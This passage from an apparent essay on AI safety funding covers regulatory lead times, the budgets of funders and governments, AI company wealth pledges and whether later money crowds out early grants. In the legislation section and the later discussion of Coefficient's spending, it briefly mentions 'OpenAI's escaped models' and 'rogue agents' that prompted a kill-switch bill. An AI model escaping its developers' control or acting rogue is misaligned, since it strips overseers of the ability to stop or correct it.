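The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028, leaving the new staff about a year to learn the job before the end of a fast world.

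Even June 2027 may be optimistic. Proposals that haven't passed by early January lapse with the current Congress, and their sponsors have to start again. Members of Congress can write bills quickly, but passing them takes longer. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how the first version of the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. Eleven AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

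### What the slow steps waited for

| Step | Time | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Drug safety bill to law | 5 years | Political will, until a scandal |
| Aviation law to first certified aircraft | 10 months | Writing rules and hiring inspectors |
| Nuclear law to first private permits | About 20 months | Writing rules and reviewing designs |
| Checking old drugs for effectiveness | More than 15 years | Expertise, staff and disputes with companies |
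| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | Agreement between governments and parliament |
| EU AI Act, entry into force to stand-alone high-risk rules | 40 months | Technical standards and political pressure |
| British taskforce to first tests | About a year | Hiring people who already had the skills |

This record only partly supports the view that money does more good if AI progress is slow. Passing a strong law can take more than a decade, and so can building a fully competent regulator. If progress is fast, there isn't that much time. But much of the delay in passing laws came from waiting for politicians to care, and funders can't easily make them care. Money is better at speeding up the work that follows, some of which takes only a year or two.

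AI scandals may also come more often when AI is moving fast. In July 2026, members of Congress responded to OpenAI's escaped models with a bill that would let the government shut down risky systems, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. According to LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that she backed the draft behind the FRONTIER Act because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. If progress slowed for ten years, there might be fewer such events, and legislators could go much longer without a reason to act.

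### Extra years can undo a regulator

A regulator that works well in 2031 may have fallen under the industry's influence by 2041, because companies will have had years to hire its staff, lobby its overseers and persuade it to see problems their way. America's Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, let no new company join the major airlines in forty years. An AI regulator influenced in the same way might be worse than none, because the public would trust its approvals.

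Governments can also repeal rules before anyone needs them. President Biden issued an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it fifteen months later. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June 2026 congressional draft that would override state AI laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the draft could override three laws aimed at developers of advanced models.

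Early rules may also fit the wrong technology. EU negotiators had to rework the AI Act within two years of the first draft. American nuclear regulators wrote their licensing rules around reactors cooled by ordinary water, and in 2019 Congress had to order them to write rules for other designs. A weak or outdated law can also block a better one if politicians think they have already dealt with the problem.

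An early regulator is less valuable if these dangers are common. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973, a loss of about 0.3% a year. David Lewis, another political scientist, found that 62% of agencies created after 1946 were gone by 1997, a loss of very roughly 4% a year. New agencies are therefore much less safe than old ones. At Kaufman's rate, 97% of agencies would survive ten more years, compared with about two-thirds at Lewis's rate.

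An agency can last for decades after it is captured, so survival doesn't guarantee that it still does its job. If a regulator had a 10% chance each year of being repealed or captured, it would have a 35% chance of still doing its job after ten years. Nobody has a good estimate of the capture rate, but even with a 10% yearly risk, the regulator would keep some of its value if AI progress is slow. If progress is fast, the world may end before the regulator is ready.

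Agencies often adapt as well. Congress gave the drug regulator new powers in 1938, 1962 and 1992, and Kelsey could resist thalidomide because of a law Congress had passed 22 years earlier in response to a different drug. The Trump administration kept the AI institute it inherited from Biden and renamed it CAISI. People and expertise seem to survive a change of government better than orders and deadlines do. The SAFE AI Act would now give CAISI far greater powers. The threat to state laws has also receded for now, since none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws on advanced AI that California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

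### What a funder can buy

Before a law passes, a funder can pay for legal research and model rules. American private foundations can't fund lobbying, but they can fund analysis that legislators use. When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline in November, Representative Don Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A good draft can still be useful if the bill fails. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, and the same senator got a narrower bill signed exactly a year later.

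Preparation of this kind may help at least as much if AI comes soon. Suppose a scandal makes politicians willing to create a regulator. An unprepared government then needs four years to get one working, while a government with draft rules, trained staff and test methods needs two. The preparation raises the chance of a working regulator before transformative AI by:

| Years until transformative AI | If scandals have a 25% chance each year | If they have a 5% chance each year |
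|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 points | 5 points |
| 5 | 33 points | 9 points |
| 15 | 2 points | 6 points |

In the example, even an unprepared government nearly always builds a regulator in time if it has fifteen years and scandals are frequent. But the example treats all regulators as equally good, and a grant that improves what a law requires can do good for as long as the law lasts. Companies still have to prove that their drugs work, more than sixty years after Kefauver's hearings led to that requirement. This lasting benefit is a reason to expect grants to do more good if AI progress is slow.

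Trained staff are the next thing to fund. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that any federal rule requiring developers to pass a test before release will constrain them only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep up. A funder can pay experienced researchers to work with a government for a year or two, which helps whether AI progress is fast or slow. A new graduate programme in AI regulation would help only if progress is slow. If politicians repeal a law, much of the benefit of either investment remains, because the next regulator can hire the same people.

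Formal European technical standards take years to agree, so money for that process does good mainly if AI progress is slow. But the test methods behind those standards can be useful immediately. Within six months of its launch, the British institute released its testing software for anyone to use, and the companies in the White House accord will soon need standards for their safety controls. Those companies will also choose and presumably pay their own auditors, which creates a risk of capture from the first day. A foundation could pay an independent group to repeat some of the audits and publish what the auditors missed.

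## How much money later funders will bring

The enormous sums reported in the news about AI philanthropy combine shares that people own, pledges to give some of those shares away, and grants that charities have already received. Most of this money could go to causes other than AI safety.

### What philanthropists spend now

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
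| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | 0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Three smaller funders | $6 million | $30 million |
| Total | about $540 million | about $1.8 billion |

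These figures are best guesses from public information, most of it from the summer of 2026. For example, Longview's 2026 figure is twice what it moved in the first half of the year. Some money may be counted twice because some funders give through others.

Coefficient's $1 billion looks too high. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. The other half has to cover AI safety, animal welfare and several other causes. If AI safety gets $600 million of that half, the total for 2026 is about $1.4 billion, still around two and a half times the 2025 figure.

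Funders can expand grantmaking quickly because the immediate limit is often the number of people who evaluate grants, and hiring more of them takes much less time than training a generation of research mentors. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world evaluate AI safety grants seriously. Coefficient's technical safety team grew from one grant investigator to three in 2025, and its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. The team thought each dollar did about as much good as before. But a charity may take years to spend a large grant, so grants can grow faster than the work they pay for.

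### What governments and AI companies spend

Governments have published budgets for some of their AI safety institutes. Britain gave its taskforce an initial £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute that grew out of it had about £66 million a year (very roughly $90 million). Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. Together the three had a little over $100 million a year, less than a third of what Longview expects to move in 2026.

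Those budgets leave out safety research that universities pay for with ordinary science grants. They also leave out separate programmes, such as the one on AI with mathematical safety guarantees for which ARIA, a British research agency, set aside £59 million. Nobody has a reliable worldwide total, and China's spending is especially hard to estimate. If governments do crowd the field with money in a world where AI progress is slow, most of that money is still to come.

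AI companies disclose even less. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value, but gives no budget for it. The rough count of 373 safety staff at four companies would imply spending of about $370 million a year, excluding computing power, if each person cost $1 million a year. Both the headcount and the cost per person are guesses.

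Company spending on safety could easily exceed philanthropy. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). If it spent 2% of revenue on safety, that would be about $650 million a year at that rate, more than all the funders in the table gave in 2025. Outsiders don't know whether the true share is higher or lower.

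Companies' public promises are a poor guide to how much money safety researchers will get. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control superintelligence, but it dissolved the team in May 2024. Its newer $1 billion commitment, described in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, consists of subsidised access to its own cybersecurity products, training, technical support and partnerships. These may prevent a lot of harm, but researchers can't apply to the programme for salaries.

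### What the new donors own and have promised

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) divides the charitable money this created into three pools. The table also includes the OpenAI Foundation and values Anthropic's shares at $87.64, their price on November 23.

| Pool | Approximate value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $220 billion in May 2026 | Owned by a nonprofit |
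| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Owned by a subsidiary of Anthropic, with no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $70 billion | Pledged, and mostly locked up until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Voluntary and revocable |

The total is about $480 billion, nearly 900 times what the funders in the first table gave to AI safety in 2025. Only a small part of it is likely to go to AI safety.

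The OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or roughly 0.02% of its assets at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (2026) describes a plan to grant $1 billion over the following year, after an earlier commitment of $25 billion with no set date. Both promises cover health research, the effects of AI on jobs, and making society more resilient to AI. In October the foundation announced $50 million for services, arts and local journalism at 163 American nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

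Anthropic's fund isn't reserved for safety either. The company says it might make large donations to ordinary nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, perhaps including workers who lose out to AI. The fund can't use any of its shares to pay for lobbying or political giving, so advocates of AI laws will have to look elsewhere for much of their money.

The founders could change their minds, and they haven't decided who will receive the money or when. They also have to wait up to a year from November 18 to sell all their shares, though they can sell some after about six months. Employees can sell sooner, but many may move their shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money already set aside for charity. These funds have no minimum annual payout, so the money can stay there for a long time.

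### How much the donors might give each year

Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, made the best-known estimate of future giving in May, before Anthropic announced its fund. Ransohoff added about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees, then assumed the donors would try to give away 10% a year:

$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

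If the companies doubled in value and donors aimed for 15%, the same calculation would give $111 billion, which Ransohoff rounds to about $100 billion. These are estimates of what donors would like to spend on all causes, if they can find projects they consider good enough. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has given a figure of roughly $40 billion a year, but as The Next Web points out, this is essentially Ransohoff's estimate again, so it adds little independent support.

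The 10% is the most doubtful number. Ransohoff's figures show foundations paying out 5% to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%, but much of this wealth isn't in either yet. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* includes the objection that rich people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, even during earlier campaigns to increase their giving. At that rate, $370 billion would produce about $4 billion to $6 billion a year.

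AI donors may well give faster than earlier donors did. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who expects them to act more urgently because they see both danger and promise in AI, though he finds that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. A donor who expects transformative AI by 2030 has a reason to hurry. If progress slows, donors will probably lose some of that urgency, and their yearly giving rate could fall even if their shares keep their value.

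### A model of the money reaching AI safety

In *AI safety philanthropic capital* (July 2026), Chuzeville tried to estimate how much of this wealth would reach AI safety, defined strictly, and how much of it the field could use well. The model starts with the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, then adjusts for when they can sell shares, how much they pay out each year and what fraction goes to safety. Chuzeville presents the result as a scenario, not a forecast.

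| | Assets | Yearly money for AI safety from 2028 | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $221.5 billion | $3.17 billion | 1.4% |
| Anthropic founders | $78.3 billion | $3.68 billion | 4.7% |
| Total | $299.8 billion | about $6.84 billion | 2.3% |

Most of the increase happens in 2028, when both groups become able to sell shares on a large scale. The money available rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, 31 times the model's 2025 baseline of $0.22 billion, then stays level until 2035. But the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well in 2028. The unused money grows to about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and 2033 is the first year in which the field can use everything that arrives.

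By 2035 the field could use $14.86 billion a year, more than twice what the model's donors supply. If its capacity kept growing at the same pace, it could use up the $20 billion during 2036.

The baseline looks too low. Coefficient alone gave about $400 million in 2025, and the named funders together gave about $540 million. Part of the difference is that Coefficient's figure includes policy work and other grants that a strict definition might leave out. Its technical safety grants came to only about $140 million. On the broader measure, the 2028 money is about 13 times the 2025 level rather than 31 times.

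The model's figure for how much the field can use in 2028 may also be too low. Funders already expect to give more than $0.92 billion in 2026, though that figure uses the broader definition. In the model, the field can use 4.2 times its 2025 spending by 2028. If that spending was $540 million, the field could use about $2.3 billion in 2028. With capacity growing by about 50% a year, it could use all the new money by 2031, and the backlog would peak at roughly $10 billion.

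Useful spending would have to grow by 49% a year to go from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $6.84 billion in 2033, which is optimistic. The number of staff at AI safety organisations has recently grown by 40% a year, and the number of technical staff by 26%. If spending grew by 26% a year, the field couldn't use all the money until 2037, and the backlog would reach about $37 billion. Spending can grow faster than staff if researchers buy a lot more computing power or hire AI agents, so 2037 isn't a firm prediction either.

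The model also leaves out existing funders and Anthropic's employees, and it predates the share sale. Revaluing the founders' pledge at $87.64 a share raises the estimated yearly funding from $6.84 billion to about $8.7 billion. But both donors would have to give far more to AI safety than they do now. The OpenAI Foundation would have to spend more than three times as much on safety as it promised in March for all its causes combined.

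### Why both sides can use the model

One argument that money does more good in slow worlds is the backlog of unspent donations. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2029, donors will have made almost $14 billion available in two years, and the field will have used about $2.3 billion of it. The other $11 billion or so will have achieved nothing by then, and an extra $100 million for ordinary grants would probably go unspent too.

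But the model gives just as much support to the view that slow worlds will be crowded with funding. Between 2028 and 2035 the field uses about $35 billion, 15 times as much as in 2028 and 2029. Earlier spending narrows the gap. If funders give about $3 billion from 2025 to 2027, total useful spending since 2025 is about $5 billion in the fast world and $38 billion by the end of 2035. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar then does about a seventh as much good by 2035 as in the fast world, before any allowance for lead times.

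If AI progress is fast, a grant helps only if it pays for something the large donors are missing or raises the amount of money the field can use, perhaps by funding the hiring of grantmakers in 2027. Raising that amount is also valuable if progress is slow, but the large donors would then have years to do it themselves.

### If AI shares fall by 70%

Nearly all this wealth is in shares of two AI companies, so an AI winter could destroy much of it. The Nasdaq index, for example, lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

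Suppose AI shares fall by 70% before 2028 and stay down, while donors keep giving the same fraction of their wealth to safety. Suppose also that the field's capacity still grows by about 50% a year.

| | Chuzeville's model | After a 70% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' assets | $300 billion | $90 billion |
| Money for AI safety each year | $6.84 billion | $2.05 billion |
| Amount the field can use in 2028 | $0.92 billion | $0.92 billion |
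| Year the field can first use all of it | 2033 | about 2030 |
| Largest backlog | $20 billion | under $2 billion |
| Amount used as it arrives, 2028–2035 | $35 billion | $15 billion |

The backlog almost disappears, because the field couldn't have used most of the lost money at first. Useful spending falls by a little under 60%. With the same $3 billion from earlier years, total spending in the slow world is now about three and a half times that of a fast world where shares hold up, down from seven times. An extra dollar in the slow world therefore does about twice as much good as it would have without the fall.

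Donors might also give a smaller share of their wealth to safety. If that share halved as well, yearly funding would drop to about $1 billion, less than funders expect to give in 2026. Founders who had lost 70% of their wealth could legally revoke their pledges.

Anthropic's fund would widen the difference in funding between good and bad markets. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, reportedly the sale price of $83 a share. If shares reached $124.50 and the board added the 2%, the fund would grow from about $70 billion to $148 billion. If shares fell by 70% from $83, the fund would be worth $21 billion.

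AI safety has already lost a major donor in this way. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the fortune of the cryptocurrency exchange's founder, had promised about $160 million to various causes by September 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November. Some people who had left their jobs to start AI safety projects then had to compete for the remaining money. A larger loss, caused by a fall in AI shares, might leave a slow world with thousands of trained researchers and too little money to employ them, whereas the field today is limited by a shortage of trained researchers.

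Slow AI progress doesn't have to cause a crash, however. AI companies could earn large profits for years from systems that fall well short of transformative AI, and donors who own their shares would then have money and time to spend it. If shares do crash, they can recover. Amazon lost more than 90% of its value after 1999 and took about ten years to regain its old peak, so if transformative AI arrives in 2040, donors who lost their wealth in a crash might be rich again by 2037.

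When a foundation chooses investments, the reason AI progress is slow matters as much as when advanced AI arrives. If the foundation bets against AI shares and they crash, it will have extra money just when other safety donors have lost theirs. If progress is slow but AI companies prosper, the same bet will lose money, and the foundation will have less to spend in the slow scenario where other safety donors have the most.

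## Whether later money replaces early money

Suppose a foundation spends $10 million in 2027 on tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, and a government would otherwise have paid for the same tests in 2032. If the government puts the money it saves into other safety work, the foundation has still added $10 million to the field. If the government builds roads instead, the foundation has only brought the tests forward by five years. That could be vital if AI progress is fast, but may hardly matter if transformative AI arrives in 2042.

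### How funders respond to each other

Medical research is probably the closest case that economists have studied, because anyone can use the results, whoever paid for them. *Strategic Interaction among Governments in the Provision of a Global Public Good* (Kyle, Ridley and Zhang, 2018) looked at spending on 15 infectious and parasitic diseases by funders in 41 countries between 2007 and 2014. The American government provided about half of the money.

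A frightening outbreak makes everyone spend more at once, so comparing budgets directly would be misleading. The economists instead used changes in the membership of the congressional committees that set research budgets. Members from places with large research universities tend to push for more medical research, for reasons that have little to do with what Britain or France wants to fund. When American funding for a disease rose by 10% in this way, other funders cut theirs by 2% to 3% the following year. Each extra American dollar raised the world total by 70 to 80 cents.

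If AI safety funders behaved similarly, the foundation's $10 million would add $7 million to $8 million to the total. That is a small loss compared with the sevenfold or thirtyfold differences that diminishing returns can produce. Kyle and colleagues couldn't tell whether the other funders were free riding or sensibly moving their money to diseases that now needed it more. They also measured the response after only one year, whereas later funders of AI safety might have ten or fifteen years to respond.

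Ordinary charities seem to lose more. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* summarises a study of more than 8,000 American charities, in which private donations fell by about 75 cents for each dollar of government grants. About 70% of that fall came from charities fundraising less once they had the grant. Among 13,000 Canadian charities, the loss was close to a dollar for each grant dollar, although direct donors gave more.

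British evidence points the other way. Economists studied more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants, including cases where two charities had similar scores and the slightly lower-scoring one got the money. Winning a grant raised a charity's total income and seemed to attract other funding. The effect was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million and lasted well beyond the year of the award.

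Many AI safety organisations are small and new and seek money for a specific project, so they probably resemble the British charities more than the American ones. But their donors are unusual. In theory, a government grant fully displaces private gifts only if donors care only about the total amount of good done. Most people also give because they enjoy it or want to be seen giving. Many AI safety funders try hard not to give for those reasons, and they consider whether someone else would fund each project.

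Such funders may behave more like participants in laboratory experiments, who can see exactly what others have contributed. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a review of earlier research, found that an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average in experiments, but was associated with a 6-cent increase in real-world data. AI safety funders could therefore withdraw more readily than ordinary donors. But they would also be more likely to move the money to another safety project, in which case the field would lose little.

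Government money can also attract company money. *The intellectual spoils of war?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) found that a 10% increase in government-funded research and development led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. Economists call this crowding in. It can help an early safety funder, whose grant does more good if it attracts other money, but if government spending in 2035 attracts company money, the field becomes even more crowded.

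The link is weaker at universities. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) estimates that 1% more federal research money goes with 0.41% more from nonprofits, but does not claim that one causes the other. Nonprofits pay for only 5% to 6% of this research and the federal government for 63%, so each additional federal dollar goes with about four cents more from nonprofits.

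### Who would pay for the work later

In their 2022 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Cook and Corlouer wrote that their model's treatment of research by outsiders was probably its biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. They thought that if outsiders do little research, a funder can ignore them, and if outsiders do a lot, the funder's own spending hardly matters. Both could be true at once, for different kinds of safety work.

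| Work | Who would probably pay later | Why some of it might still lack money |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI systems follow instructions and stop inventing facts | AI companies | Companies may stop at the faults customers notice |
| Testing whether AI can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and protecting models from theft | Governments | Agencies may keep the results secret |
| Checking companies' safety claims | Regulators, or the companies themselves | Companies that pay auditors can choose lenient ones |
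| Investigating how governments use AI | Mostly philanthropists | Few officials want to pay for their own critics |

Early money for the work in the first row is the easiest to replace. A company that sells an AI assistant loses customers if the assistant ignores their requests, and it will pay to fix that whether or not a foundation paid for research on the problem ten years earlier. The early research may still have helped, but mostly by saving the company some time.

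Money labelled as spending on a problem may do nothing to replace philanthropy. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put private giving for nuclear security at about $47 million a year, compared with $63.4 billion a year from the American government. The government's money goes largely to nuclear forces, while philanthropists pay for research, public education and ideas about how to avoid nuclear war, so adding the two together would wrongly make another philanthropic dollar look almost worthless. Toma argues that governments follow narrow national interests and need an outside check.

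Governments sometimes pay for that check. The US Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes on behalf of Congress and often embarrasses the agencies that run them. If slow AI progress gave countries time to set up similar bodies for AI, the last row of the table would become more crowded too. A funder could help found such a body, but would find it much harder to replace one that a government had shut down or kept secrets from.

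### Donors who own AI companies

If AI progress is slow, AI companies and their owners may pay for much of the safety work, including some of the checks on the companies themselves. Anthropic's founders have pledged shares worth about $118 billion. A report that lowered the company's value by 1% would reduce that pledge by about $1.2 billion, nearly as much as all philanthropists will probably give to AI safety in 2026. Even founders who wanted none of the money for themselves might think the report had done more harm than good, because they would have less to give away.

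This conflict of interest can matter even if donors never interfere, because an organisation that hopes for another grant next year has a reason to pick a subject less likely to upset them. Founders could remove most of the conflict by selling their shares and giving the money to grantmakers who own none, but they can't yet sell all their shares and may not want to.

A foundation without AI shares can pay for investigations that these donors would find awkward, and it keeps that advantage however much they give. It could lose the advantage through mission hedging. If it holds AI shares, it has the same conflict of interest as the founders. If it bets against those shares, it makes money whenever a group it funds publishes bad news about an AI company, and the company would certainly point this out. A foundation that wants to fund watchdogs should probably hedge with assets that don't depend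 on any one of the companies they investigate.

### Steering the money that comes later

An early funder can also try to influence what later funders buy. The problems it funds affect which questions look respectable and who has the experience to advise a government. It can also pay for a test that others later adopt as a standard.

Charity fundraisers do something similar. According to the NBER summary, a common rule of thumb for a large new project is to raise about 30% of the money from a few big donors before announcing it. This assures other donors that the project will go ahead, and a large gift from a well-informed donor suggests the project is good. A foundation could do the same for a research institute or computing cluster that no single donor wants to fund alone.

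Steering becomes more valuable as later spending grows, so it can offset crowding. Say $1 million spent on designing a better safety test improves all later testing by 5%. In a slow world with $100 million of later testing, that is worth as much as $5 million of extra testing. In a fast world with only $5 million of later testing, it is worth $250,000, so the foundation would do better to spend the $1 million on running tests. If crowding makes each dollar of testing in the slow world do a seventh as much good, the foundation's best option there does about 0.7 times as much good as its best option in the fast world. Without steering, it would do 0.14 times as much.

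The 5% is doubtful because later funders will have their own advisers, and a government with a billion-dollar budget may never hear of the test. The early funder might also choose badly. If everyone adopts a standard that misses the most dangerous failures, the harm also grows with the amount spent later.

### Influence may get more expensive

Cook expected the price of influence over AI development to rise steeply as more groups tried to sway AI developers and more developers entered the race. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 90% as much influence in 2017 as in 2015, when Coefficient Giving began making grants in this area, and 60% as much in 2022. Eventually it would buy only 2% as much, so influence would cost 50 times its 2015 price. Cook's 90% range works out to 10 to 1,000 times. Cook says some of these guesses took as little as five minutes.

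A fiftyfold rise favors buying influence early, but the same essay assumes that influence halves every 2.8 years, which favors waiting. On those figures, a dollar spent in 2022 bought 30 times as much influence as a dollar will buy at the eventual price. Fading would cancel that advantage after about 14 years, even before counting investment returns, so someone who expected AI in 2045 would have done better to wait.

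About 47% of the effect of a dollar spent on influence today would remain after three years, and 2% after fifteen. That favours the fast world by 20 to 1. If the effect faded by only 5% a year, the fast world's advantage would be less than 2 to 1. Access to a particular company's leaders probably fades quickly, while a law, a widely used test or a trained official may last much longer.

In a Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor give several reasons to expect safety researchers' access to the leading AI projects to fade. Many people in AI safety now work for the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, so the companies are more likely to adopt their methods and listen to unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems might be sentient. If a government ran the leading project, safety researchers would find it harder to reach the people in charge, even after spending years making political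 connections. If the leading project were Chinese, most of today's contacts would be of little use.

This makes early efforts to steer later spending less valuable if AI progress is slow, but it doesn't mean the later money will be spent better. If government officials in 2040 ignore outside researchers, they may fund the wrong work, and the neglected problems will still need funding. An early funder that loses its influence over the large budgets may therefore find better projects for its own small budget.

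### Old problems can lose their funders

The number of funders working on a problem can fall even as people have more time to notice it, as happened with nuclear weapons. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) reports that 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The end of the Cold War explains part of the decline, but the decline had started earlier. Some funders thought arms control had stalled, and others doubted that private money had made much difference.

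The field then came to depend on a few large donors. The MacArthur Foundation provided about $15 million of the $47 million a year that Toma counted. In July 2021, seven months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the foundation announced that it would leave the field. Its board had decided that its goals for 2025, which included ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material, were no longer realistic.

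Other funders replaced only part of the money. MacArthur made about $30 million in final grants, including flexible support for ten of the field's main organisations. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), nearly half of the ten found some replacement funding during that period, and most were worried about being able to carry on as before. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) describes Carnegie as now the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Carnegie and several newer donors also set up a joint fund. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) records that the fund received nearly 500 applications in its first open call and gave 12 of them a total of $5.44 million.

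By contrast, foundation giving to limit climate change more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, when it reached $6 billion, according to Menon and Dooley's *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (2026). The 2024 amount is over 100 times Toma's figure for nuclear security. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the total including individual donors was between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion, or about 2.1% of all philanthropy.

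Even so, more than 70% of the foundation grants aimed at a single country or region went to the United States and Europe. Menon and Dooley note that funders had known about this gap for years, yet it grew in 2024. Foundations often lacked local partners and staff who could judge projects in unfamiliar places. AI safety funders could leave similar gaps, perhaps by paying for more research in California and London while hardly anyone funds it in China or India.

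If AI progress is slow, interest in AI safety could follow the path of either climate change or nuclear war. Interest in climate change keeps returning because people notice heatwaves and floods, and companies can make money from clean energy. Most people, however, go years without thinking about nuclear war. AI's dangers will be hard to forget if it takes jobs and causes regular accidents on its way to becoming transformative. But donors may turn to other causes if AI remains a dull and fairly reliable office tool for fifteen years.

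But a shortage of money doesn't prove that more of it would do much good. MacArthur left partly because it no longer expected to reach its goals. Nuclear security may have had few funders in the 1990s and 2010s because governments weren't listening, and an extra $10 million wouldn't necessarily have changed that. If AI progress is slow and a funder finds a neglected field, it still needs to find out why other funders left.

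### After an AI winter

In answer to Kokotajlo's 2020 question about short and long timelines, one person suggested that AI safety would be neglected on both short and very long timelines, and that more people would work on it on timelines in between. On very long timelines, there would probably have been an AI winter, after which people would have stopped thinking about AI and might dismiss safety researchers as false prophets.

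Little in late 2026 suggests that an AI winter is near. But if transformative AI takes another twenty years, something must have slowed the current trend, and a long period of disappointment with AI is one of the likelier explanations.

An AI winter would greatly reduce crowding. If yearly effort on AI safety grew by 25% a year, the field would do about 29 times as much work over fifteen years as over three. If yearly effort fell by 10% a year, roughly the rate at which the number of foundations funding international security fell between 1984 and 1994, the field would do only about three times as much. A project with a long lead time could easily make up for a threefold difference in total effort.

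The funder would still need people to pay. In the MacArthur Foundation evaluation, a few grantees said that women and people of color who had recently entered the nuclear field were the first to leave when money and working conditions got worse. AI safety researchers could leave even faster, since many can earn more elsewhere. By the time interest in AI returned, the field might have few people left who remembered how to do the work. A grant that kept twenty good researchers employed through the AI winter could do far more good than the same grant in 2026, when hundreds of millions of dollars are already available to hire people like them.

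## What models of spending and investing conclude

A foundation can keep researchers employed through an AI winter only if it still has money when one begins. That depends on how fast it spends now and what investments it holds until then.

A common reason for putting fast worlds first is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. Work for a world where transformative AI is two years away has to be done now, while most of the work for a world where it is fifteen years away can wait until people know more. On this view, funders should pay for fast-world work today and turn to slow-world work later if transformative AI has not arrived by then.

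This argument is about which work to do first, and it can hold even if a dollar does more good in the slow world. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, and a dollar does one unit of good in the fast world and two in the slow one. A dollar spent today on work that helps only in the fast world does ½ × 1 = 0.5 units of expected good, while a dollar saved for the slow world does ½ × 2 = 1. The foundation should then save most of its money, but spend this year's grants on fast-world work.

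The argument fails for projects with long lead times. Suppose transformative AI will arrive at the start of 2040, and a training programme needs eight years before its graduates do useful research. If the programme starts in 2027, its graduates have five years to work before transformative AI arrives. If it starts in 2030, they have two. If the funder waits until 2032 to be sure that AI progress is slow, the graduates have none.

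*We need unhobbled donors* makes a similar point about organisations, which need years to earn policymakers' trust. It also argues that new donors may not be ready to spend in 2028 or 2029 if AI is close by then, and that existing donors lose little by giving too early compared with giving too late. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* describes a couple already acting on this view, who are drawing down their savings and plan to stop paying into their retirement accounts so that they can give more now. The years some work takes and the possibility that AI is close are both reasons to spend soon, but they favour different projects.

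### A model of how fast to spend

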